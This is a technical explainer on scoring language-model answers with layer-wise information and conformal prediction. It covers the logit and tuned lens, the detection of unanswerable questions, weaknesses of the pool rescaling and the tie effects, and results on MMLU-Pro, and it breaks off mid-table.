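Here g′ and g are two copies of a model, with g′ further trained to predict the label from the input and g to predict it from an empty string. If g gives a label a probability of 1/3 and g′ gives it 0.9, the PVI is log₂ 2.7, or 1.43 bits. The PVI is negative if the input makes the label less likely, although the average PVI over the dataset can't be negative.

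Ethayarajh and colleagues computed PVI for BERT-base, an early language model, on three datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and one about grammar. The mean PVI was 2.5 to 3.0 bits higher for examples the model classified correctly than for those it got wrong. In all three datasets, predictions started to be wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits, and a conformal score needs this kind of consistent cutoff when the data distribution shifts.

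This result doesn't carry over directly to sampled answers, because Ethayarajh and colleagues always computed PVI for the true label. A high value means the model gave the true label a high probability, which makes a correct prediction likely almost by definition. A deployed system has to score answers without knowing which are true. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained separate models for each dataset, so the common cutoff doesn't show how one fixed model would behave on a new subject.

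### Reading a hidden state as a prediction

A language model produces a prediction only after its last layer, so measuring information at an earlier layer requires a way to turn its hidden state into probabilities. The usual method relies on the fact that each layer adds an update F to the state it receives:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token. This gives a raw value for each token, and the softmax function converts the raw values into probabilities. These steps make up the model's output head. All hidden states have the same length, so a program can apply the same head to any of them:

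p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)).

Researchers call this the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes it as setting the updates of all remaining layers to zero. At the last layer there are no remaining updates, so the lens returns the model's actual output.

### Computing LI for a short answer

For an answer y with T tokens, Wang and colleagues define

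H_ℓ(y | x) = −(1/T) Σ log p_ℓ(y_t | y_<t, x),

H_ℓ(y | ∅) = −(1/T) Σ log p_ℓ(y_t | y_<t, ∅),

I_ℓ = H_ℓ(y | ∅) − H_ℓ(y | x),

LI = Σ I_ℓ, taken over all layers.

The symbol y_<t stands for the answer's tokens before position t. The program feeds the finished answer to the model twice, once after the question and once without the question, and reads the probability of each answer token at every layer. This step generates no new text.

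In a simplified example, the question is about the man behind The Chipmunks and the answer is "David Seville". Each name is one token, and the model has only three layers. The table gives the probability at each layer of "David", and of "Seville" after "David".

| Layer | "David", with question | "Seville", with question | "David", without | "Seville", without | H with question | H without | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
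| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 5.76 | 5.06 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 3.36 | 2.71 |

At layer 2, for example, H with the question is −(ln 0.10 + ln 0.40)/2 = 1.61. At layer 1, the question lowers the probability of "David", so that layer's term is negative. The answer's LI is −0.69 + 2.30 + 2.71 = 4.32 nats.

H_ℓ, which Wang and colleagues call a predictive entropy, is the average negative log-probability of one particular answer. It therefore differs between candidate answers to the same question, unlike an ordinary entropy, which averages over everything the model could say.

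Dividing by T makes the score depend on wording. In the answer "Walt Disney", "Walt" almost determines "Disney", with or without the question. If the question makes "Walt" 100 times more likely and leaves the probability of "Disney" unchanged, the term is (ln 100)/2 = 2.3. A one-token answer with the same hundredfold increase gets 4.6.

### The last layer's contribution

At the last layer L, p_L is the model's output distribution, and the definition simplifies to

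I_L = (1/T) log [p(y | x) / p(y | ∅)].

This is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, divided by the answer's length, except that it uses the model's probability for the answer without the question in place of the answer's true overall frequency. It needs only output probabilities, so a user with no access to the hidden states could compute it through any interface that returns the probabilities of a supplied text. LI is therefore an internal score with an output-level score as one of its terms. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar quantity, the gain in log-probability that a retrieved document brings to the correct answer, and classes the version computed from output probabilities as a direct log-likelihood measure.

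None of the output scores in the earlier comparison subtracts a no-question baseline. If LI gives smaller sets than LAC or answer frequency, the cause could be the subtraction, the additional layers or both. Testing I_L alone as the score would separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing this.

### LI as a detector of unanswerable questions

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, introduced LI for a different task. They gave a model a passage and a question and tried to detect questions that the passage doesn't answer, since these often lead a model to invent something. Their score is

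LI(c → q) = Σ [H_ℓ(q | ∅) − H_ℓ(q | c)],

where c is the passage and q the question. It measures how much the passage helps the model predict the words of the question, and it requires no training.

The experiments used Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the headline results come from the smallest. The main datasets were CoQA and QuAC, which contain conversational questions about passages, and CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation. Each had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

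The information I_ℓ rose and fell with depth, and some middle layers, such as layer 6, already separated answerable from unanswerable questions well. But the signal at any single layer was unstable. For example, at the last of 32 layers, adding the instruction "Is this answerable?" had different effects in different datasets. The sum over layers was more regular on QuAC, where it increased as the instructions became more explicit. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector should use all layers.

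Their numerical evidence for this comes from two other datasets, SQuAD and Natural Questions. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent.

| Method | SQuAD | SQuAD, with instruction | Natural Questions | Natural Questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LI, all layers | 74.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 57.3 |
| Last-layer probe | 51.8 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| First-layer probe | 26.1 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 21.1 |

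The 23-point advantage on SQuAD shrinks to less than one point on Natural Questions. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy near 56 per cent would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The rows also differ in method. The single-layer figures come from a probing technique that Slobodkin and co-authors published in 2023, not from I_ℓ at the first or last layer, so the SQuAD result can't show how much of the advantage comes from adding layers. The first-layer figures are also strange. If the task had two classes, reversing every decision of the first-layer probe would give 73.9 per cent on SQuAD, almost as good as LI, and 83.0 per cent on Natural Questions, far better than LI. Either the task had more than two classes or something was wrong with that baseline.

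The main experiments were a closer test because their baselines included pointwise usable information at the first and last layers. Kim and colleagues report that LI beat the baselines on all three datasets, but they show these results only in charts.

A small case study in the same paper uses a children's story about a fish, which answers the question "What was the name of the fish?" but not "Were they excited?" Without an instruction, the two questions had LI values of −6.8 and −7.7 bits, a gap of 0.9. Their last-layer values were 1.2 and 0.2, a gap of 1.0. The other layers together contributed about −8 bits to each question, so they did not help separate the two. With an open-ended instruction, the gap was 0.7 bits for LI and 0.6 for the last layer. The other layers accounted for the gap only with the yes/no instruction, when it was 0.6 bits for LI and zero at the last layer. Over 100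 QuAC questions, however, the average LI with that same instruction was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones.

LI was also related to correctness in a test on 100 QuAC questions that added the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?" LI averaged 0.47 for correct replies to answerable questions, 0.51 for correct refusals of unanswerable ones, and close to zero for incorrect replies to either kind.

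### From detecting bad questions to ranking answers

Wang and colleagues keep the formula but replace the passage with the question and the question with the answer, so the score can differ between answers to the same question. The earlier score, LI(c → q), doesn't include an answer, so, like semantic entropy, it gives all candidates for a question the same value. Its success at detecting unanswerable questions is therefore no evidence that LI(x → y) can rank David Seville above Walt Disney. The earlier results do support the weaker claim that layers before the last can contain signals of reliability that the last layer has lost.

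LI may not rank answers well, even in principle, because it measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, and a question can also raise the probability of a wrong answer on the right topic. Suppose the question raises the final probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.60 and that of an obscure wrong answer from 0.0005 to 0.02. The wrong answer's probability has risen by a factor of 40 and the correct answer's by a factor of 12, so the last layer's term is 3.7 for the wrong answer and 2.5 for the correct one. The output probability would rank them correctly. Layerwise CP limits this problem by averaging LI with answer frequency, since the model would rarely sample an answer with a probability of 0.02.

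In other cases the subtraction helps, such as when a model is biased toward a common name or option A regardless of the question. That bias raises both probabilities, so it largely cancels in the ratio.

### Early layers and a head trained for the last one

Training fits the output head only to the last layer's hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this the logit lens's critical limitation, because earlier states may be in a format that the head can't decode. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the last input token.

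They also found that the lens was systematically biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

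This bias affects LI less than it affects a raw probability. If a layer's reading always exaggerates the raw value of a certain token by the same amount, the exaggeration appears in both H_ℓ(y | ∅) and H_ℓ(y | x) and mostly cancels. But if the layer stores information in a different format, subtraction can't recover it, and I_ℓ is mainly noise.

The tuned lens is a correction for the format. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues train a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ so that

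TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. The training needs ordinary text but no labelled answers. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted text better at every depth. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it, so a team may not have to train a new one for every version of a model.

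Later work confirms that the choice of lens matters most in the middle of the model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model moves from "best" to "worst" when it completes the phrase about the best of times. The tuned lens shows these steps from layer 3, while the logit lens shows them only at layers 9 to 11, with everything earlier looking like noise. Other researchers avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which uses the logit lens to study how models choose between writing systems, analyses only the last ten layers. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues compared the distributions at each layer with the final output and found highly irregular curves for individual tokens. They switched to comparing the hidden states directly and searched for each curve's turning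 point only from layer 10 onwards.

Layerwise CP uses the logit lens at every layer, and some evidence suggests that this does little harm. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using features from either the logit lens or the tuned lens. On TriviaQA, accuracy with the logit lens was 78.2 per cent for LLaMA-3-8B, 77.9 for LLaMA-2-13B and 77.6 for LLaMA-2-7B. With the tuned lens, it was 0.1 to 0.4 points lower. This result may not apply to LI, because a trained classifier can learn to ignore a noisy layer, whereas LI adds every layer's term to the total.

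Replacing the logit lens with the tuned lens might not help Layerwise CP either. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final distribution, not to bring out the extra distinctions that Wang and colleagues hope to find in earlier layers.

### What an equal sum rewards

LI gives each layer the same weight, but it doesn't give the same weight to each change between layers. Because each hidden state includes the updates of all earlier layers, a gain at layer 10 usually persists and is counted again at every later layer. With I_0 = 0, the sum can be rewritten as

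LI = Σ (L − ℓ + 1)(I_ℓ − I_{ℓ−1}).

In the three-layer example, the changes are −0.69, 3.00 and 0.41. Their sum, weighted by 3, 2 and 1, is again 4.32. Without the weights, the sum would equal the last layer's value.

An answer therefore scores higher if the question makes it more likely at an early layer. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, a common misconception gains 2 nats at layer 10 and keeps them, while the correct answer gains nothing until layer 28, when it gains 4 nats and keeps them. The misconception's LI is 23 × 2 = 46 and the correct answer's is 5 × 4 = 20, even though the correct answer has the larger gain at the last layer. This could matter most in subjects such as mathematics, where the correct answer depends on several steps of computation.

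Early emergence can also indicate confidence. Bu and colleagues observed that tokens for well-established concepts tend to appear and stabilise in earlier layers. Which effect is stronger depends on the questions.

For multiple choice, the early layers may not distinguish the options at all. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models with up to eight billion parameters. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 per cent at the output. On MMLU, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks within the first half of the layers. In the second half, the top prediction kept switching between the letters, with some bias towards A in the middle layers.

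An intervention that didn't use the lens supported this division. Gupta and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state during an MMLU question with one from a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late layer.

If the larger models behave the same way, the first half of the layers adds a similar amount to the LI of every option. This shared amount doesn't affect the ranking, and Layerwise CP removes it by rescaling LI within each pool. The rest of those layers' contribution is noise and letter bias. Suppose each of 16 early layers adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats to the difference between two options. The total noise is 1.2 nats if the layers' errors are independent and 4.8 nats if they are identical. Neighbouring layers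 have similar hidden states, so their errors are probably correlated. A true advantage in the later layers would have to exceed this noise.

The definition allows a sum over any subset of layers, so a team could leave out the first half. Wang and colleagues use all layers by default and do not report a comparison with other subsets.

### An undefined "no question" input

Kim and colleagues compute H_ℓ(q | ∅) with an empty string in place of the passage. Wang and colleagues say only that ∅ denotes the absence of the question context. Their prompts contain worked examples as well as the question, so ∅ could mean an empty input, the examples without the new question, or the whole prompt, including the answer options, without the question's wording.

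These choices give different scores. Suppose the question raises the probability of option B to 0.60. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.001 at the start of an empty text, the last layer's term is ln(0.60/0.001) ≈ 6.4. If the input instead ends with three worked examples and the word "Answer", a letter is already likely and B might have a probability of 0.25, so the term is ln(0.60/0.25) ≈ 0.9.

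For multiple choice, the effect on rankings should be modest as long as the input is the same for every question. H_ℓ(B | ∅) is then a constant, and changing the input only adds a fixed amount to each letter's score. For open questions, the baseline differs between answers, because the probability of an answer such as "David Seville" depends on whether the input signals that a quiz answer will follow or leaves open any kind of text. In CoQA, each question comes with a passage, so it is also unclear what to remove. Removing only the question measures the question's contribution, while removing both also includes the passage's.

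The choice doesn't follow from the theory, because LI departs from it here. Ethayarajh and colleagues train a separate model to predict labels from an empty string, so that the baseline is the best prediction possible without the input. LI uses a pretrained model that hasn't been fitted to empty strings, and reads it through a head fitted to another layer. The guarantee that usable information is never negative on average therefore doesn't apply to LI. In Kim and colleagues' results for QuAC without instructions, LI was typically −4 to −5 bits. LI is better understood as a score inspired by usable information than as an estimate of it.

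Skipping the training has an advantage for conformal prediction, because the same question and answer always have the same LI, whatever other questions are in the dataset. PVI would change whenever someone retrained the two models on new data.

### The cost of reading every layer

Kim and colleagues estimate that LI takes 1.01 to 1.16 times as much computation as a single pass through the model, compared with 11 times for asking the model to judge its own answer and 100 times for semantic entropy. The second pass adds little computation because its input is the question without the passage. Their estimate is based on the number of passes and excludes the computation needed to apply the output head at every layer.

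LLaMA-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters, 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Applying the head once takes 4,096 × 128,000, or about 0.52 billion, multiplications. An ordinary forward pass takes about 7.5 billion per token, which includes applying the head to the last layer. Applying it to the other 31 layers adds about 16.3 billion, a little more than twice the forward pass. Computing only the answer token's raw value wouldn't avoid this work, because the softmax needs the raw values of every token in the vocabulary.

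LI needs these projections twice for each answer token, once with the question and once without. The amount of added arithmetic depends on the length of the answers, because prompt tokens don't need projections. Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens and the model samples ten answers. If each answer has five tokens, LI adds about 50 per cent to the arithmetic of sampling. If each has 36 tokens, the limit in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the total more than triples. Running time may grow less than the arithmetic, since the projections all use the same matrix and a graphics processor can handle many of them at once.

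For multiple-choice questions, measuring LI takes negligible extra computation. The answer is a single token, so one set of projections after the prompt gives the LI of every letter, however many answers the model samples. If the "no question" input is fixed, the program computes the baseline only once for the whole dataset. The projections then add less than half a per cent to the computation needed to process a 500-token prompt. LI alone could score all ten options of an MMLU-Pro question without any sampling, but Layerwise CP still draws 50 samples per question because it also needs the frequency of each answer.

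## From layer-wise information to a set of answers

Each sampled response has its own LI, and the typical size of LI varies between questions and models. A conformal threshold requires a score for each distinct answer that is roughly comparable across questions. Layerwise CP produces this score by rescaling LI within each pool and averaging it with answer frequency.

### The steps

For each question, calibration or new, the program does the following.

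1. Sample M responses from the model.
2. Compute the LI of each response.
3. Rescale the LI values within the pool: rescaled LI = (LI − min) / (max − min + ε). The minimum and maximum are taken over the M responses, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.
4. Group the responses by answer. If n responses give answer a, its frequency is F_f(a) = n/M.
5. Average the rescaled LI over those n responses to get the answer's internal support, F_LI(a).
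6. Compute the reliability score F(a) = 0.5 F_LI(a) + 0.5 F_f(a).

None of these steps uses the correct answer. The program then computes the calibration scores, the threshold and the prediction sets from F in the usual way.

For multiple choice, the fifth step changes nothing, because the same letter after the same prompt always has the same LI. For open questions, different wordings of the same answer have different LI values. If three responses name David Seville and their rescaled values are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, that answer's internal support is 0.6. Taking the highest value instead would favour frequent answers twice, since an answer with more responses has more chances of a high LI.

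### A pool of ten responses

Suppose a multiple-choice pool contains option A six times, B three times and C once, and their LI values are 4, 5 and 1. The range is 5 − 1 = 4, so, ignoring ε, A's rescaled LI is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75.

| Answer | Samples | LI | Rescaled LI | Frequency | F | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
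| C | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the prediction set is {A, B}.

Frequency alone ranks the answers in the same order but puts A well ahead of B. Its nonconformity scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so any threshold from 0.4 up to 0.7 returns A alone. With LI included, only thresholds from 0.325 up to 0.35 return A alone. Including LI helps if B is correct, because a much stricter threshold still includes B, but if A is correct, the set usually contains an unnecessary answer.

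Frequency alone is unreliable because ten samples measure the model's preferences poorly. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 9,604 samples. By the same formula, ten samples give a margin of error of 31 percentage points. Frequency scores also produce many ties. Su and colleagues break these with two further output-level terms, while Layerwise CP uses LI.

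However, the combined score is sensitive to stray answers. If C's LI were 3 instead of 1, A's rescaled LI would fall to 0.5 and its F to 0.55, below B's 0.65. If the model had sampled A a seventh time instead of C, A would have the lowest LI in the pool and an F of only 0.35. In both cases, the set at the threshold of 0.40 would contain only B, although nothing about B has changed and A has at least twice as many samples.

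An outlier can also make LI almost irrelevant. If C had an LI of −15, the rescaled values of A and B would be 0.95 and 1.00, and frequency would determine which ranked higher.

### Why the coverage proof still applies

The coverage proof ranks the new question's score among the calibration scores and requires the same procedure to produce all of them. Layerwise CP meets this condition, even with rescaling within the pool, because each score depends only on its own question, the correct answer and the responses sampled for that question. If the minimum and maximum LI came from the calibration set, only the calibration questions would set the scale, so their scores would no longer be exchangeable with the new question's score.

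A team also has to fix the weights before calibration, because tuning them on the calibration questions would fit the score to those questions but not to the new one. The loss of coverage from tuning them this way is usually modest. For example, a team might try 11 weights at α = 0.1. Even if the 11 thresholds varied independently and the team always chose the one with the lowest true coverage, average coverage would fall by about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 calibration questions and about 5 points with 100. Neighbouring weights give similar scores, so the actual loss should be smaller.

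Wang and colleagues state that the method works for any weights specified "before evaluation". A reader could take this to allow choosing the weights after calibration but before testing, which the proof does not permit. They took their own weights of 0.5 from earlier work, so the problem doesn't arise in their experiments.

Su and colleagues choose the weights of their score on a separate validation set, but they compare the candidate weights using thresholds from the calibration set, so the choice still depends on the calibration scores. A strict version would also compute the thresholds for this comparison on separate questions.

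### Where the equal weights come from

Wang and colleagues take the equal weights from Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*. Jiang and colleagues had a different aim, which was to choose one answer from several responses more accurately than a majority vote. Their score for an answer is

V(a) = λ · consistency(a) + (1 − λ) · frequency(a).

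Consistency for an answer is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of the responses that give that answer, measured at one layer just before the model states its choice. The idea is that an answer is less trustworthy if the model reaches it from very different internal states. The score doesn't use LI or any comparison with the question removed.

Jiang and colleagues tested four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with 6 or 12 responses per question. They tuned λ and the layer on half of the questions and tested on the other half. On questions where the responses disagreed, using raw hidden states improved average accuracy over a majority vote by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Using an external text model instead improved it by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

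For raw hidden states, the best λ averaged between 0.29 and 0.44, so frequency usually received more weight than consistency. For hidden states converted into sparse features, the best λ ranged from 0.45 to 0.73. Jiang and colleagues describe the overall optimum as close to 1:1, but they also say that λ depends on the model and dataset and needs tuning. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they describe equal weighting as "strong and stable".

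Equal weights also affect the two methods differently. Consistency is not rescaled, so two answers with similar consistency get similar terms, and a large majority usually wins. Layerwise CP stretches the LI values across the whole range from 0 to 1 even when they differ only slightly, unless the differences are so small that ε matters.

In a multiple-choice pool with only two answers, this means LI alone determines the ranking. The answer with the higher LI gets F = 0.5 + f/2, where f is its frequency, and the other gets (1 − f)/2, which is always lower. If 19 of 20 responses choose A but B has a slightly higher LI, B gets 0.525 and A gets 0.475. Frequency still affects how these answers compare with answers to other questions.

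### What rescaling removes

Rescaling makes pools comparable when the offset or spread of LI differs between questions. LI values of 4, 5 and 1 give the same result as 24, 25 and 21, or as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

But the level of LI may be informative. If a question raises the probability of its best answer far less than most questions do, the model may know little about the subject. Rescaling removes this information, because the pool with values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same scores as the pool with 4, 5 and 1.

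The original use of LI relied on such differences between questions. Kim and colleagues' detector of unanswerable questions improved steadily as they discarded the 10, 20 and 30 per cent of predictions with the lowest LI. Layerwise CP discards the level of LI before scoring, so it can't benefit from a similar signal even if LI between questions and answers carries one.

Only frequency still distinguishes a familiar question from an unfamiliar one. Suppose 50 responses to an MMLU-Pro question are spread evenly over ten options. The responses look like random guesses, yet the option with the highest LI gets an internal support of 1, so its F is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. In any multiple-choice pool with at least two answers, the answer with the highest LI has an F above 0.5.

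### When every response agrees

A multiple-choice pool in which all responses give the same letter has no range of LI values. The numerator in the third step is zero for every response, so the answer's internal support is 0 and its score is

F = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

If 19 of 20 responses had given that letter and it had a higher LI than the other answer, F would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. One different response would therefore nearly double the majority answer's score. An answer that appears only once in 20 samples of another question gets 0.525 if it has the highest LI in its pool, so it ranks above the unanimous answer.

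This follows from the published equations, but the code could behave differently. Wang and colleagues give no value for ε and no separate rule for unanimous pools, and they don't say how their code handles them. If it computes LI separately for each response, rounding can produce tiny differences between identical answers. If ε is smaller than these differences, the rescaling stretches them over the full range, and a unanimous answer gets an essentially arbitrary score. Computing LI once for each distinct letter would avoid this.

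The problem is milder for open questions, where responses with the same meaning usually differ in wording and therefore in LI. If ten responses agree in meaning but not all in LI, at least one has a rescaled value of 0 and at least one has 1. The average of the ten values is then between 0.1 and 0.9, so F is between 0.55 and 0.95. Ten identical responses again get 0.5, which is lower than the score for ten paraphrases of the same answer.

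Unanimous pools can be common. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 12 responses per question, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the same answer every time to 39 per cent of MedMCQA questions and 57 per cent of MMLU questions. Across all four models and benchmarks, the share ranged from 18 to 66 per cent. The shares for Layerwise CP may differ because these models reasoned before answering and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Layerwise CP samples a single token at a temperature of 1.0, which should produce more disagreement, but its top-p setting makes a pool unanimous whenever one letter has a probability of at least 0.9.

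### Ties and empty sets

Every calibration question with a unanimous correct answer has a nonconformity score of exactly 0.5. Suppose a large calibration set has the following scores.

| Calibration questions | Share | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool, correct answer has a high F | 35% | below 0.5 |
| Unanimous pool, correct answer | 40% | 0.5 |
| Mixed pool, correct answer has a low F | 20% | above 0.5 |
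| No correct answer in the pool | 5% | infinite |

At α = 0.3, the threshold has to cover 70 per cent of these questions. Scores below 0.5 cover only 35 per cent, so the threshold is 0.5, which admits all the unanimous answers and raises coverage to 75 per cent. The threshold and coverage are the same for every α from 0.25 to just under 0.65, so the user cannot adjust the error rate by changing α within this range.

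Wang and colleagues measured miscoverage below the target at all three risk levels they tested. Ties would lower miscoverage, but ties at one value produce the same miscoverage at every α they affect, so they could not by themselves explain three different rates.

Frequency scores also tie all unanimous answers, but at zero. The threshold is above zero for most risk levels, so these ties are harmless. Layerwise CP places the ties in the middle of the scale, where the threshold is more likely to be.

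A threshold below 0.5 excludes every unanimous answer. In the first example, the threshold of 0.40 returns {A, B} for the mixed pool and an empty set for a pool of ten As. The empty set here would mean that the model gave the same answer every time, although an empty set normally suggests that the model has no good answer.

On exchangeable data, the coverage guarantee limits how often unanimous pools produce empty sets. If the threshold is usually below 0.5, nearly every unanimous pool counts as a miss, so the share of such pools can't be much more than α. This limit no longer holds if the subject changes. A team might calibrate on a subject where most pools are mixed, get a threshold of 0.45, and then deploy on an easier subject where 60 per cent of pools are unanimous. At least 60 per cent of the new sets would be empty, even if the model answered every question correctly.

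This should be rare at low risk levels. At α = 0.1, a threshold below 0.5 requires about 90 per cent of calibration questions to have both a mixed pool and a correct answer with an F above 0.5. A model whose answers to the same question differ that often will seldom rank the correct answer so reliably, so excess coverage from ties is probably the more common problem.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is a separate rule for unanimous pools, such as setting their internal support to 1. A unanimous answer then has F = 1 and is always in the set. In the example with α = 0.3, the 40 per cent of questions with unanimous correct answers now have the lowest scores, and the threshold falls below 0.5 to cover another 30 per cent of questions, all with mixed pools. Coverage is the requested 70 per cent, and the sets for mixed pools are smaller.

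The rule amounts to a new score, so the guarantee holds if the team fixes it before calibration and applies it to all questions. Applying it only to calibration questions would lower the threshold without changing the scores of new unanimous answers, which could exclude many of them from the sets. Applying it only after calibration is safe, since it can only add answers to the sets, but it leaves the threshold higher than necessary. Whether the team applies the rule to all questions or only after calibration, it also admits every wrong answer that the model repeats in all its samples.

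Another option is to replace the pool's minimum and maximum with two constants chosen on separate data. These data don't need labels, because the program can compute LI for sampled answers without knowing which are correct. Suppose the constants are 0 and 5. The table shows F for the pool from the first example and for a pool whose LI values are a tenth as large.

| Answer | F with LI of 4, 5 and 1 | F with LI of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 |
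|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.06 |

With the fixed scale, the score still reflects that the second question may be unfamiliar. The scale also separates unanimous answers, giving 1.00 to one with an LI of 5 and 0.55 to one with an LI of 0.5. Values outside the range need a rule, such as treating anything above 5 as 5, which creates some new ties.

Kim and colleagues used a fixed conversion, a logistic regression fitted on a small held-out set, to turn LI into a probability that a question is answerable. Without an instruction in the prompt, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.365 with 10 labelled examples and 0.187 with 100. Even a fitted scale can therefore be quite inaccurate on the dataset it was fitted to.

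The coverage guarantee requires that the constants not depend on the calibration scores and that calibration and deployment use the same values. It doesn't require the scale to suit a new subject. If typical LI values differ between history and physics for reasons unrelated to correctness, a fixed scale carries this difference into the scores, while rescaling within the pool removes it. The fixed scale could therefore work better within one subject and worse across subjects, so a team would have to test both.

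Random tie-breaking corrects only the excess coverage and does not change the ranking. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a randomised form of conformal prediction that avoids ties. In a simple version, the program draws one random number for each question and adds a tiny multiple of it to the nonconformity score of every answer to that question. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) proves that coverage still holds for randomised scores if the noise is independent of everything else. The noise must have the same distribution for calibration and new questions, and the user must not redraw it when a set looks too large.

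In the example with α = 0.3, the threshold would then fall within the group of tied scores and admit seven-eighths of the unanimous answers. Coverage would be exactly 70 per cent, giving the user precise control of the error rate, but the sets would be less useful because one unanimous pool in eight would get an empty set by chance.

Azizi adds the noise only when scoring calibration questions, so the answer sets are not random. The noise can only raise a score, so any correct answer whose noisy score would be at or below the threshold also qualifies without the noise, and coverage holds. In Layerwise CP, however, this would not remove the excess coverage, because a threshold slightly above 0.5 would still admit every unanimous answer.

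## What the experiments with layer-wise scores show

Wang, Kuang and colleagues tested Layerwise CP on five open models: Qwen-2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Vicuna-13B. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and two benchmarks with open-ended questions, TriviaQA and CoQA. The models answered each open-ended question 10 times, each MedMCQA question 20 times and each MMLU-Pro question 50 times. The results are averages over 100 random trials.

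The main test calibrates a threshold on one of the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and applies it to another, which gives 182 ordered pairs. The baseline, SConU-Pro, refuses questions that look different from those in the calibration set. In its original cross-subject tests, SConU-Pro built its prediction sets from answer frequency alone.

### Miscoverage by set size

Besides EMR and APSS, the experiments report size-stratified miscoverage (SSM). The program groups the test questions by the size of their prediction sets and takes the miscoverage of the worst group:

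SSM = max over k of (misses among sets of size k) / (number of sets of size k).

Suppose that, of 100 questions, 60 get a set with one answer, 30 get a set with two and 10 get a set with three. The correct answer is missing from 12 of the one-answer sets, 3 of the two-answer sets and none of the three-answer sets. The EMR is then 15 per cent, and the SSM is 12/60, or 20 per cent. A user would be wrong to trust short sets more than long ones here, because the shortest sets miss the correct answer most often.

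SSM is noisy because it takes the maximum miscoverage over groups, and some groups may be very small. In *SConU*, Wang and colleagues measured it for Qwen-2.5-14B on MedMCQA with a score based on option probabilities. When they used 70 per cent of the questions for calibration instead of 50, SSM rose from 0.358 to 0.371, although miscoverage fell slightly for sets of one and two answers. The miscoverage of three-answer sets varied more between trials because fewer test questions were left, and more variation in any group raises the average maximum.

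An empty set never contains a correct answer, so if the program counted empty sets as a group, a single one would make SSM equal to 1. All the SSM values for Layerwise CP are below 0.35, so either the tests produced almost no empty sets or SSM leaves them out. If SSM leaves them out, it would not reveal the empty sets that Layerwise CP can return when all responses agree.

### Results when the subject changes

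Layerwise CP had lower miscoverage and smaller sets than SConU-Pro for every model.

| Model | EMR, SConU-Pro | EMR, Layerwise CP | APSS, SConU-Pro | APSS, Layerwise CP | SSM, SConU-Pro | SSM, Layerwise CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.153 | 0.128 | 2.31 | 1.91 | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.145 | 0.120 | 2.18 | 1.82 | 0.214 | 0.189 |
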